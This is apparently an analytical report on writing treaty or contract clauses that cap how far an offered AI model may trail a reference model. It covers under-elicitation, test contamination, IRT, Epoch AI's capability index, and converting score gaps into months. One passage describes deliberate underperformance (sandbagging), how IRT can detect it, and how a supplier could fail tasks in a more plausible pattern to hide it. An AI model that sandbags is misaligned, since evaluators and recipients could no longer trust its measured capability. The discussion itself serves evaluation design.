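Companies normally want their newest model to score as high as possible. Under a clause that limits the benchmark gap, however, the supplier gains if the reference model scores low and the offered model scores high, because it can then meet its obligation with an older or cheaper model. The recipient has the opposite incentive.

The supplier can lower the reference model's score by under-elicitation, which means testing a model with settings or tools that keep it from doing its best. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model run in twelve ways. In the standard setup, where the model decides which notes to carry forward from move to move, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum reasoning effort and 17.5 per cent at low effort. In the adapted setup, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, it scored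 between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level of effort. A supplier could therefore report a score as low as 17.5 per cent or as high as 99.9 per cent and accurately describe how it got that score.

The effect doubles when each model can have a different setup. Faisal gives scores on both setups for GPT-6.2 Astra and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8 per cent on the standard one and 97.5 on the adapted one. If Astra is the reference model and Argon the offered model, the possible gaps are these:

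| Setup for Astra (reference) | Setup for Argon (offered) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 70.3% | Standard, 49.8% | 20.5 |
| Adapted, 100% | Adapted, 97.5% | 2.5 |
| Standard, 70.3% | Adapted, 97.5% | −27.2 |
| Adapted, 100% | Standard, 49.8% | 50.2 |

The supplier would choose the pairing of scores in which the offered model is 27 points ahead, and the recipient would choose the one in which it is 50 points behind. Requiring the same setup for both models rules out these extremes, but the gap is still either 20.5 or 2.5 points depending on which setup is used, so the clause has to name the setup as well as the test.

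People also mix test setups when they have no agreement to evade. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9 per cent was widely compared with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapted setup and Sol's from the standard one.

The recipient has fewer ways to distort the result, because the lag usually prevents it from running the reference model. But it can still cite the highest published score for that model and test the offered one carelessly. Even a small omission in testing is enough to distort the result. For example, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies how the model should format its answers on mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

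The supplier's commercial interests give the recipient some protection. A company that advertises 99.9 per cent to its customers will find it hard to defend a score of 17.5 to an evaluator. The clause can therefore use the developer's best published score as a minimum for the reference model, provided that the offered model is tested with a comparable setup. But published scores change. TNW reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five figures after the Astra launch. Its FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83. The first change, of 9.8 points, is almost as large as the gap that a ten-point clause allows. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points. The clause should therefore fix the date on which a published score counts.

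The supplier can raise the offered model's score by training it on the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it did not. This is no sign of training on the test, but with so few problems, even a 30-point difference was not statistically significant, so a moderate amount of cheating could go unnoticed.

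ExploitBench gives stronger grounds for concern. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5. OpenAI worried that the models had already seen the vulnerabilities, so it built a new version from ones that became known between June and August 2026. On that version Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5, so the gap grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. Contamination may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the new tasks may also be harder or the scoring stricter. OpenAI later changed Sol's score on the new version to 11.5, using a reasoning level that customers cannot buy, and told Fortune it was looking into changing it back.

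A supplier might also test one model and deliver another. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results that came from an internal build, and Yann LeCun, the company's former chief scientist, later said that it had fudged the results. The evaluator should test the offered model through the access the recipient will use, with the same safeguards.

### Held-out tests and outside evaluators

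Held-out tests make it harder to train a model for the evaluation. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 suggest that such tests are worth the effort, since both models looked better in their developers' own reports than on PortBench. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise reports top scores only on non-public tasks.

A test of a closed model is never completely secret, because the evaluator has to send the tasks to the developer's computers. This is why ARC Prize calls the set it uses for frontier models "semi-private". It requires developers to agree to keep no data, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers because they are open-weight models, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. In an access agreement, the supplier would have the strongest motive to train on the tasks and would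 also be the party most likely to see them. The evaluator should use fresh tasks for each round, or run the models on computers that the supplier does not control.

An outside evaluator prevents the easiest forms of manipulation, but it has to be independent of both parties. CAISI would be a poor judge of whether the United States had kept a promise to a recipient, because it is part of the US Commerce Department, which also handled the export controls on Fable 5. It can also stop publishing results. Khanna (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to the department in August that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate their outputs. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses them, does not let donors delay or edit results, and has outside academics review its methods. A joint evaluation by one institute from each side, like the one of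 Kimi K3, would suit an access agreement better. It would still depend on the supplier letting the recipient's institute test new models, which Washington discouraged for a time in Britain's case.

Fixed budgets stop either side from giving one model more time or money than the other. CAISI limited each model to a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, counting output more heavily than input. It also gave every model the same basic software for using tools. This makes the scores comparable, but they may be well below what the models can achieve. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for these reasons.

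A budget that is large enough for models in 2026 may also be too small for a model from 2028. The limit would lower the newer model's score more, so the measured gap would shrink, to the supplier's benefit. ARC Prize's policy caps a test run at $10,000, yet the cheapest of its twelve published runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $17,332. The evaluator could run both models at two budgets and use the larger gap, which would leave the supplier little reason to argue for a low limit.

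Choosing the tests in advance prevents both parties from picking favourable ones after they see the results. It also leaves time for the supplier to train for them and for scores to saturate. A better clause fixes the fields, the weights and the selection method in advance, but leaves the evaluator to draw the tests after the supplier has handed over final versions of both models. It should also allow for measurement error. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's 8 July evaluation and 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later, so a supplier whose measured gap is one point over a ten-point limit may in fact be within it.

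Keeping a benchmark secret prevents the recipient from checking it. CAISI has published only a short description of PortBench, so a recipient told that its model is nine points behind could not find out whether the tasks resemble its own work or whether the scoring is sound.

But the recipient can safely see more of the test than the supplier can. It doesn't train the offered model, so it can't use the tasks to raise that model's score. Its inspectors could read the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, while the supplier's staff could not. The supplier would then object that it was being judged on a secret test, and that the recipient might press for tasks on which the offered model does badly. The evaluator can partly answer this objection by publishing each test and the models' answers after retiring it. Both sides could then check the marking, but only after the recipient had spent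 months using whichever model it received on the basis of the original score.

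## Measuring the gap on a capability index

A clause that names individual tests needs new ones every few months, and each replacement can change the measured gap between the same two models. A capability index reduces this problem by putting the results of many tests on one scale. The clause can then read, "The offered model shall score no more than eight points below the reference model on the index." The parties no longer have to agree on every test, but they must accept the statistical method that converts test results into index points.

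### Ability, difficulty and odds

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. It uses one table of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. When evaluators apply it to AI, the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

The simplest version of IRT gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

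σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving the task. The chance rises to 88 per cent if its ability is two units higher than the difficulty, and falls to 12 per cent if it is two units lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. A model gets a high ability estimate by solving tasks that most other models fail.

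The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, whether easy or hard.

CAISI used this version of IRT in its May 2026 evaluation, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. On its scale, as CAISI later specified, 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The 460-point gap multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

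| DeepSeek V4's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 |

This is one reason why the same two models can score far apart on one benchmark and almost level on another, even though their gap in ability is the same in every row.

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of success on a single task, so a negotiator who uses it to predict overall benchmark scores will expect too large a difference. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 32 per cent, so the odds differ by a factor of about five. On SWE-Bench Verified, the factor is only 1.5. These factors fall below 14 partly because a benchmark score averages over easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek V4 has a 1 per cent chance on half of a test's tasks and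 a 99 per cent chance on the other half, and GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds on every task. DeepSeek V4 would average 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 would average 56 per cent, so the odds based on their overall scores would differ by a factor of only 1.3.

Each of the two scores has a margin of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, give or take 40, and the factor is between 11 and 18. That is precise enough for a clause with a limit of, say, 300 points. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 999, would satisfy it, but DeepSeek V4 would not. The margins are too wide for closer cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 with a margin of 46, which is 51 points below DeepSeek V4, but that difference could be due to chance.

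### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

The ECI uses a related formula, but treats each benchmark as a single item and works with the overall score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

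Unlike a CAISI point, an ECI point changes the odds of success by an amount that depends on the benchmark. A gain of ten ECI points multiplies the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. A clause with an eight-point limit therefore sets a precise limit on the index, but doesn't determine how much difference the recipient will notice in a particular kind of work.

The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of one. On the old test, model P scores 50 per cent and model Q scores 88, so Q is two units above P. On the new test, Q scores 12 per cent and model R scores 50, so R is two units above Q and four above P. R would score about 98 per cent on the old test, where it would be hard to tell apart from an even better model.

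In practice the slopes are unknown too, so placing a new test requires at least two models that have taken both it and tests already on the scale, preferably with middling scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks in the ECI as 41.

A saturated test can stay in a capability index because it still separates older models and connects them to newer ones. New tests separate the most capable models. Under a single-benchmark clause, switching tests can make the measured gap jump, but an index combines results from old and new tests into one estimate of each model's capability.

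However, a new test is almost useless for comparing the best models while they all fail almost every task, as they first did on ARC-AGI-3. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The first model to do well may then score too high on the index, which would make the gap look larger than it is until more results arrive.

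An independent comparison supports the general order of models on the ECI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures capability with a different set of benchmarks, and its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. But a high correlation is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong. Judging by the growth rates the paper reports, the two measures still typically differ by roughly four ECI points on a single model, which is half of an eight-point limit.

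The two indices that a drafter is most likely to consider also space the models differently:

| Model | CAISI, May 2026 | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 158.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 155.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April version) | 800 | 149.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 149.3 |

Opus 4.6 is 43 per cent of the way from DeepSeek V4 to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 61 per cent of the way on the ECI. No single factor converts gaps on one index into gaps on the other, so the parties can't agree on a number before choosing the index.

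### When the top model rarely fails

An index has no maximum score, but it still needs tasks that the best model fails. If all tasks are equally difficult, a model that solves 99.9 per cent of them has about ten times the odds of solving a task as one that solves 99 per cent, a difference of 400 points on CAISI's scale. On a test of 285 such tasks, the size of CTF-Archive-Diamond, the two models would differ by fewer than three failures on average, so one faulty task could move the score by more than the agreed lag.

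CAISI's mathematics tests have reached this stage. In CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, five models took three mathematics tests, and the lowest score was 95 per cent.

Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjustments such as allowing for random guessing. A reference model that scores above 90 on almost everything would therefore have no ECI, and nobody could measure the gap. Missing scores can also delay a measurement. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no ECI in Epoch AI's late-May data, five weeks after the model's release. The clause should state what applies until a score exists. It could keep the last valid result in force, but only for a limited time, since the supplier could otherwise benefit from withholding the new model from testers.

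### Wide intervals and paired comparisons

In the same data, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.35, with an interval from 155.79 to 167.47. The interval is 11.7 points wide, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. It extends much further above the score than below it because results on moderately hard tests limit how weak a model can be, but ruling out a higher capability takes harder tests.

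The best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.60, with an interval from 148.44 to 159.28. The two intervals overlap, but much of the error is common to both models, so a recipient's lawyer would be wrong to argue that the overlap makes it impossible to say which is better. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of a hard test, the scores of all the models that did well on it rise together, and the gaps between them change less than the scores themselves.

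Epoch AI deals with this by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the benchmark scores many times, refits the index on each sample, and compares the two models within each refit. From January to May 2026, the average gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11 points. That interval is about a third as wide as the one for GPT-5.5 Pro alone, though some of the narrowing comes from averaging over five months.

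The clause should therefore require an interval for the gap itself, calculated from paired refits, and specify whether the recipient must prove a breach or the supplier must prove compliance. Suppose the limit is eight points and the measured gap is nine, with an interval from seven to eleven. The supplier can keep offering the same model if the burden of proof is on the recipient, but must offer a better one if the burden is on the supplier.

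### Refits and versions

Each update of the ECI refits all the scores together. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. The gap between two models can move more than slightly, as the versions of late May and 1 September show:

| | Late May 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 161.71 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 151.00 |
| Gap | 7.75 | 10.71 |

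Under an eight-point limit, a supplier offering a model with Kimi K2.6's scores would have complied in May but not in September, though neither model had changed. The update can also change which model is ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 by half a point in May and trailed it by almost two points in September. The newer scores may well be more accurate, since the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro had shrunk to about six points, but a supplier that had planned its releases around the old scores would still object.

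The September scores also do not establish which model is at the frontier. Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.5 points of each other, with intervals about six points wide. This uncertainty matters a great deal if the clause gives the recipient rights that depend on which model ranks first. It matters little if the clause defines the lag as a number of points, because changing the reference model barely alters the gap.

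Freezing one version for the whole agreement would stop these changes, but the frozen set of tests would soon saturate. The parties could instead set a schedule for refits, such as one every six months, and take both scores from the same refit. If the gap exceeds the limit only because of a refit, the agreement could give the supplier time to adjust before counting it as a breach.

A clause that refers only to "the ECI" would let each side choose a version, so it should name the publisher, code, data and release. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an independent refit with more benchmarks and human baselines, which arrives at different values even though it uses nearly the same two anchor models. Notes on *Epoch AI* by an outside author report that Anthropic has its own version, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable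 with the public ones.

The scale can change too. The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the predicted scores. Stretching the scale doesn't change them either if the slopes are reduced to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it may revisit these anchors. If it halved the distance between them, every gap would halve, and an eight-point limit would allow twice the difference in capability. A safer clause would set the limit at 40 per cent of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is eight points on the current scale.

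The anchor models also get harder to test. Once OpenAI closes GPT-5's API in December 2026, outsiders may be unable to run new benchmarks on it. The index will then have to connect new benchmarks to GPT-5 through later models, and each link can add error. An agreement that relies on the ECI could require the supplier to keep the anchor models available to the evaluator.

### One score for every setting

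An index score may not reflect the version of a model that the recipient uses. The independent refit scores each reasoning level separately, but the ECI gives each model one value, based on its best score on each benchmark. In the May data, Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 at 158.22 whether it runs with the highest reasoning effort, low effort or no reasoning. A supplier could therefore cite the score of the strongest setting while giving the recipient access only to the weakest.

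Using best scores also makes under-elicitation harder, because a better result from another tester replaces any poor result that a supplier publishes for the reference model. For the offered model, the evaluator should treat the setting that the recipient gets as a separate model and give it its own entry.

Differences in scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, add to the problem. Ho and colleagues note that the results they took from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a finding that changing the scaffold can move one model's score on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 30 percentage points. CAISI uses uniform software and budgets, which makes the scores in its index easier to compare but limits the index to tests that CAISI runs itself.

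### Whether IRT works for AI models

Item response theory (IRT) and its standard software were developed for exams with many students and few questions, whereas AI evaluations have few models and thousands of tasks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this difference matters.

A simulation study took task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated the results that models with those abilities would produce. Because the true abilities and difficulties were known, the study could test whether an estimation method recovered them. It compared four methods under three common versions of item response theory (IRT), in 18,000 simulated conditions.

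The classical methods could become impossible to compute on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and task difficulties when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are likely at the frontier, where a few companies release groups of similar models. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a related warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate task parameters well, and CAISI used 35 models.

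The study doesn't invalidate CAISI's 460-point gap. CAISI uses the simplest version of IRT, which needs less data because it estimates only one number per task, and an error in one task's difficulty has little effect among thousands of tasks. Rankings of models with close scores, such as DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, are more doubtful. The study applies less directly to the ECI, which has many more models than benchmarks. The ECI's weakness is that some models have only a few scores.

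*Model or Scaffold?* uses a check that an agreement could require. The evaluator simulates results from its own fitted index, refits the index to those results, and checks whether this recovers the original abilities. If the recovered gap between two models is often off by more than the agreed margin, the index isn't precise enough for the clause.

IRT can also help enforce an agreement. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten tasks chosen to suit each model were enough to recover the full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 per cent. A recipient could repeat such a test every month. The study also used IRT to detect a change of model behind an API and naive sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance with little effort to hide it. IRT predicts which tasks a model of a given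 ability should solve, so a model that fails easy tasks and solves hard ones stands out. However, a supplier that knows the method could fail tasks in a more plausible pattern. The results also come from safety tests and may not carry over to capability tests.

### Weighting the fields

Measuring capability with a single number means assuming that a model's strengths rise together. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true and chose a single number for simplicity. Claude models did better than expected from their index scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, where Google's Gemini models did better than expected.

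The weights determine how much such a strength counts. CAISI counts every field equally, while the ECI gives a field more weight when its benchmarks do more to separate current models. Neither method reflects a particular recipient's needs. Changing the list of fields can also change the measured gap. CAISI's May evaluation covered abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 was far behind, but its July report listed no test of it.

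A general index can hide a large gap in a specific capability. In the September data, Kimi K3's ECI was 157.33, 5.2 points below Fable 5's, so a supplier offering a model like Kimi K3 would be well within an eight-point limit. But Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models on ExploitBench, so the general score would have been misleading for a recipient that wanted the model for cyber defence.

One solution is to set a separate limit for each important field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from the tests in one field. The results stay on the general scale, so a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. But a field needs at least two scores between 5 and 95 per cent, so the narrower index runs out of useful tests sooner.

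Epoch AI's cyber index adds tests that the general index doesn't use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the top open-weight model on the cyber index in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. From January to May, the average lag on the general index was four months. Open-weight models therefore seem to trail by more in cyber, though the two figures cover different dates and models.

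CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the reverse. CAISI placed the model's overall capability on par with GPT-5.2 (December 2025), but its cyber capability on par with Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Britain's AISI found that the lag depends on the type of cyber task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months.

A "cyber" limit therefore needs a description of the tasks it is based on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the roughly fifteen benchmarks in the cyber index mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. A state that wants to find and fix weaknesses in its own software would need other tests.

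### Pressure on the index's keeper

Research groups publish capability indices to inform readers, but once a treaty depends on one, a change of two or three points could decide whether a state gets a new model. The group maintaining the index would face pressure over routine choices, such as which benchmarks to add and when to publish. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, criteria that leave plenty of room for judgement. An ordinary update widened the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 by three points, so a change of that size made under pressure would be hard to detect.

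Companies in the likely supplier state already have ties to the ECI. Google DeepMind funded the methods paper, and two of its five authors work there, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues used. There is no sign that either company has influenced the scores. But a supplier could cut funding or delay a tester's access to a new model, and most recipients have nothing comparable to withhold.

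Companies can also influence the data without contacting the keeper, by publishing only the results that suit them or by training a model to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI counters selective reporting with its own tests and independent leaderboards, but accepts that some models will still look better than they are. Training the offered model for many benchmarks takes more work than training it for one, though it would be easier to raise the rating of a model with only four or five scores in the index.

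Publishing the method is a partial defence. The code for the ECI is public, so an institute on each side could repeat the calculation and show how the gap changes when any one benchmark is left out. If removing a single benchmark changes the finding from breach to compliance, the evaluator should examine that benchmark before anyone acts on the result. Both institutes would still have to take results from private benchmarks on trust.

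### Task length as another scale

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that is easier to explain, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. A clause could require the offered model's horizon to be at least a third as long as the reference model's.

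The time humans take to complete a task sets its difficulty, so adding new AI models doesn't change the scale, whereas it can on the ECI. Ministers can also picture a four-hour task more easily than an ECI score of 158.

The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of the time horizon and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, under an eight-point limit, the offered model's horizon could be as short as about a third of the reference model's. The September gap of 10.7 points between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 would mean GPT-5.5 Pro could handle tasks more than four times as long.

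But the conversion rate between ECI points and time-horizon doublings isn't stable. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the pace of progress on the ECI nearly doubled during 2024, while progress on the time horizon sped up by 40 per cent. If both figures are right, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about a third more ECI points than before. The parties should therefore choose one scale rather than convert between the two.

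The biggest limit on measuring time horizons is the supply of long tasks. To measure a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it often fails, and they need to know how long those tasks take people. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Timing three experts on a single 17-week task would take almost a year of paid work. Without long enough tasks, testers can report only that a model's horizon is longer than their longest task, and they cannot measure the gap between two models that both pass it.

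A horizon also depends on the field. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* describes a study of cyber attacks that used ten security professionals to calibrate time estimates for 291 tasks. The best models in the study succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours, and the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. These figures don't measure a model's horizon on legal cases or laboratory experiments.

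A horizon measured at a 50 per cent success rate also does not show what a government can safely delegate, because two models with the same horizon can fail at different rates on much shorter tasks. A recipient that plans to run public services on the offered model could ask for a horizon at 95 or 99 per cent. Testers would need many more attempts to measure it, because failures would be rare and a few faulty tasks could account for most of them.

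## Turning a score gap into months

Ministers will find a limit in months easier to understand than one in index points, so negotiators may want to measure the lag with scores but state it in time. The clause could then read, "On the ECI, the offered model shall be no more than six months behind the frontier." A calendar rule counts months from a model's release, but this clause would count them from when the frontier first reached the offered model's score, so a weak model released yesterday could be a year behind.

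The evaluator has to convert a score gap into time, and can reasonably do so in several ways. For one model and one table of scores, these methods give lags ranging from five months to more than eight. The agreement therefore has to specify the conversion rule as well as the number of months.

No access agreement has produced data of this kind yet, so the evidence comes from comparisons between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. The open-weight model stands in for the offered model.

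### Looking back and looking forward

The time gap is backward-looking because it measures the time since the frontier was at the offered model's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time until models like the offered one reach the current frontier.

An evaluator can measure only the backward-looking gap today, because it depends on scores and dates that already exist. In the September scores from Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025 with 153.1 points. The first open-weight model to match it was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. The forward-looking gap from Gemini 3 Pro was therefore almost eight months, but an evaluator could not have measured it in November.

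*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) forecast the forward-looking gap by estimating when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026. The trend for all leading Chinese models gave a gap of 11 months, with a 90 per cent range from about 9 to 14, while the trend for Moonshot alone gave 8.6 months. Mythos Preview had no public ECI, so scaling01 estimated its score by converting it from Anthropic's own version of the index.

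Averaging past forward-looking gaps may understate the lag, because the average leaves out every level that the followers have not reached yet, and those levels may have the longest gaps.

A forward-looking gap can still work as a deadline. The supplier could promise to offer within six months a model that scores at least as high as today's best. The parties would not need to forecast anything, because the supplier decides what it offers and the evaluator only has to check the score at the deadline.

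The backward-looking gap has its own weakness, because it ignores how far the frontier has moved above the offered model. As scaling01 points out, Mythos Preview has no effect on Kimi K3's backward-looking gap, because Kimi K3 scores far below it. If a supplier releases a model 20 points better than any before it, the recipient's measured lag doesn't jump, and then grows by only one day per day. A recipient that worries about sudden jumps also needs a limit in points.

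### Kimi K2.6 under five rules

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60 in Epoch AI's late-May table. The two best-known models on either side of it are GPT-5, which scored 150.00, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was 8.4 months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5's launch, and 5.0 months behind if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's.

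The table also lists GPT-5 Pro, which falls between the two and set a new record of 150.21 points on 7 October 2025. Measured from the last record it beat, Kimi K2.6 is therefore 6.4 months behind. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.21 points more than GPT-5, far less than the error in either score, but counting it as a record shortens the lag by two months.

Frontier scores rise in steps because companies launch models only every few weeks or months. A new model's score will rarely match an old one's exactly, so the rule needs a way to date scores that fall between two steps. scaling01 describes three options: use the next frontier model above, use the next one below, or fit a smooth line through the record scores. A fourth is to interpolate, assuming that the frontier rose evenly between the two launches.

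| Conversion rule | Date when the frontier was at Kimi K2.6's level | Lag on 20 April 2026, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| Line fitted through the records | late September 2025 | 6.8 |
| Last record below (GPT-5 Pro) | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 |
| Interpolation between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 25 October 2025 | 5.8 |
| First record above (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |

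With a six-month limit, a supplier offering a model like Kimi K2.6 would comply under the last two rules and breach the limit under the first three. The supplier's lawyers would argue for using the first record above, and the recipient's lawyers would argue for using the last record below or the fitted line.

The line in the table is fitted to the 13 models that set records from September 2024 to April 2026, and rises by about 13 points a year. scaling01 prefers a fitted line because it doesn't favour either side and depends less on when models happened to launch, but concedes that it can hide a real change in the trend. A fitted line also needs a start date, which can change its slope. Epoch AI's trend since September 2024, which includes later models, rises by 14 points a year. When Epoch AI started the line in April 2024, it rose by about 15. An eight-point gap equals 7.4 months at 13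 points a year and 6.4 months at 15.

A quicker method is to divide the score gap by the yearly pace, but the result changes whenever a new model takes the top score. On 20 April the best model in the table was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, a lag of 5.3 months at 14 points a year. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the same calculation gave 6.6 months.

The rule must also restrict the comparison to models that set records. Otherwise, the supplier could count from any closed model that the offered one beats, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, which were never at the frontier. Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025 and scored 150.94, slightly less than Kimi K2.6, so the supplier could count from its release and report a lag of four months. Counting from the still newer GPT-5.4 mini would reduce the reported lag to one month.

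Updates to the index affect the rules differently. In the September data, Kimi K2.6's score fell to 151.00 but stayed between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The lags of 6.4 and 5.0 months therefore did not change, but a line through the September records puts it 7.6 months behind. Kimi K3's score changed more, from a preliminary 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from the first results to the 157.3 that Epoch AI later gave it. Both scores are between the same two records, so its lag stayed between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

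All these figures are as of Kimi K2.6's release. If a recipient were still using the model on 5 December 2026, its lag behind Gemini 3 Pro's launch would have grown from 5.0 to 12.5 months. A clause that tests the lag only on delivery would not cover this increase.

### When a model counts as having caught up

Epoch AI's study of open-weight and closed models measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so it includes this ageing. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better than it. The lag is the number of days since that date, and it averaged four months over the period.

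"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an older record if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the paired refits of the index, even if it was behind in the rest. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose by two months, to six.

The generous test makes sense for researchers who don't want to report a difference that may be noise, but in a contract it rewards poor measurement. The fewer tests a model has taken, the wider its margin of error, and the more likely it is to beat a much newer record in 5 per cent of refits. A supplier could therefore shorten the measured lag by keeping the offered model away from testers.

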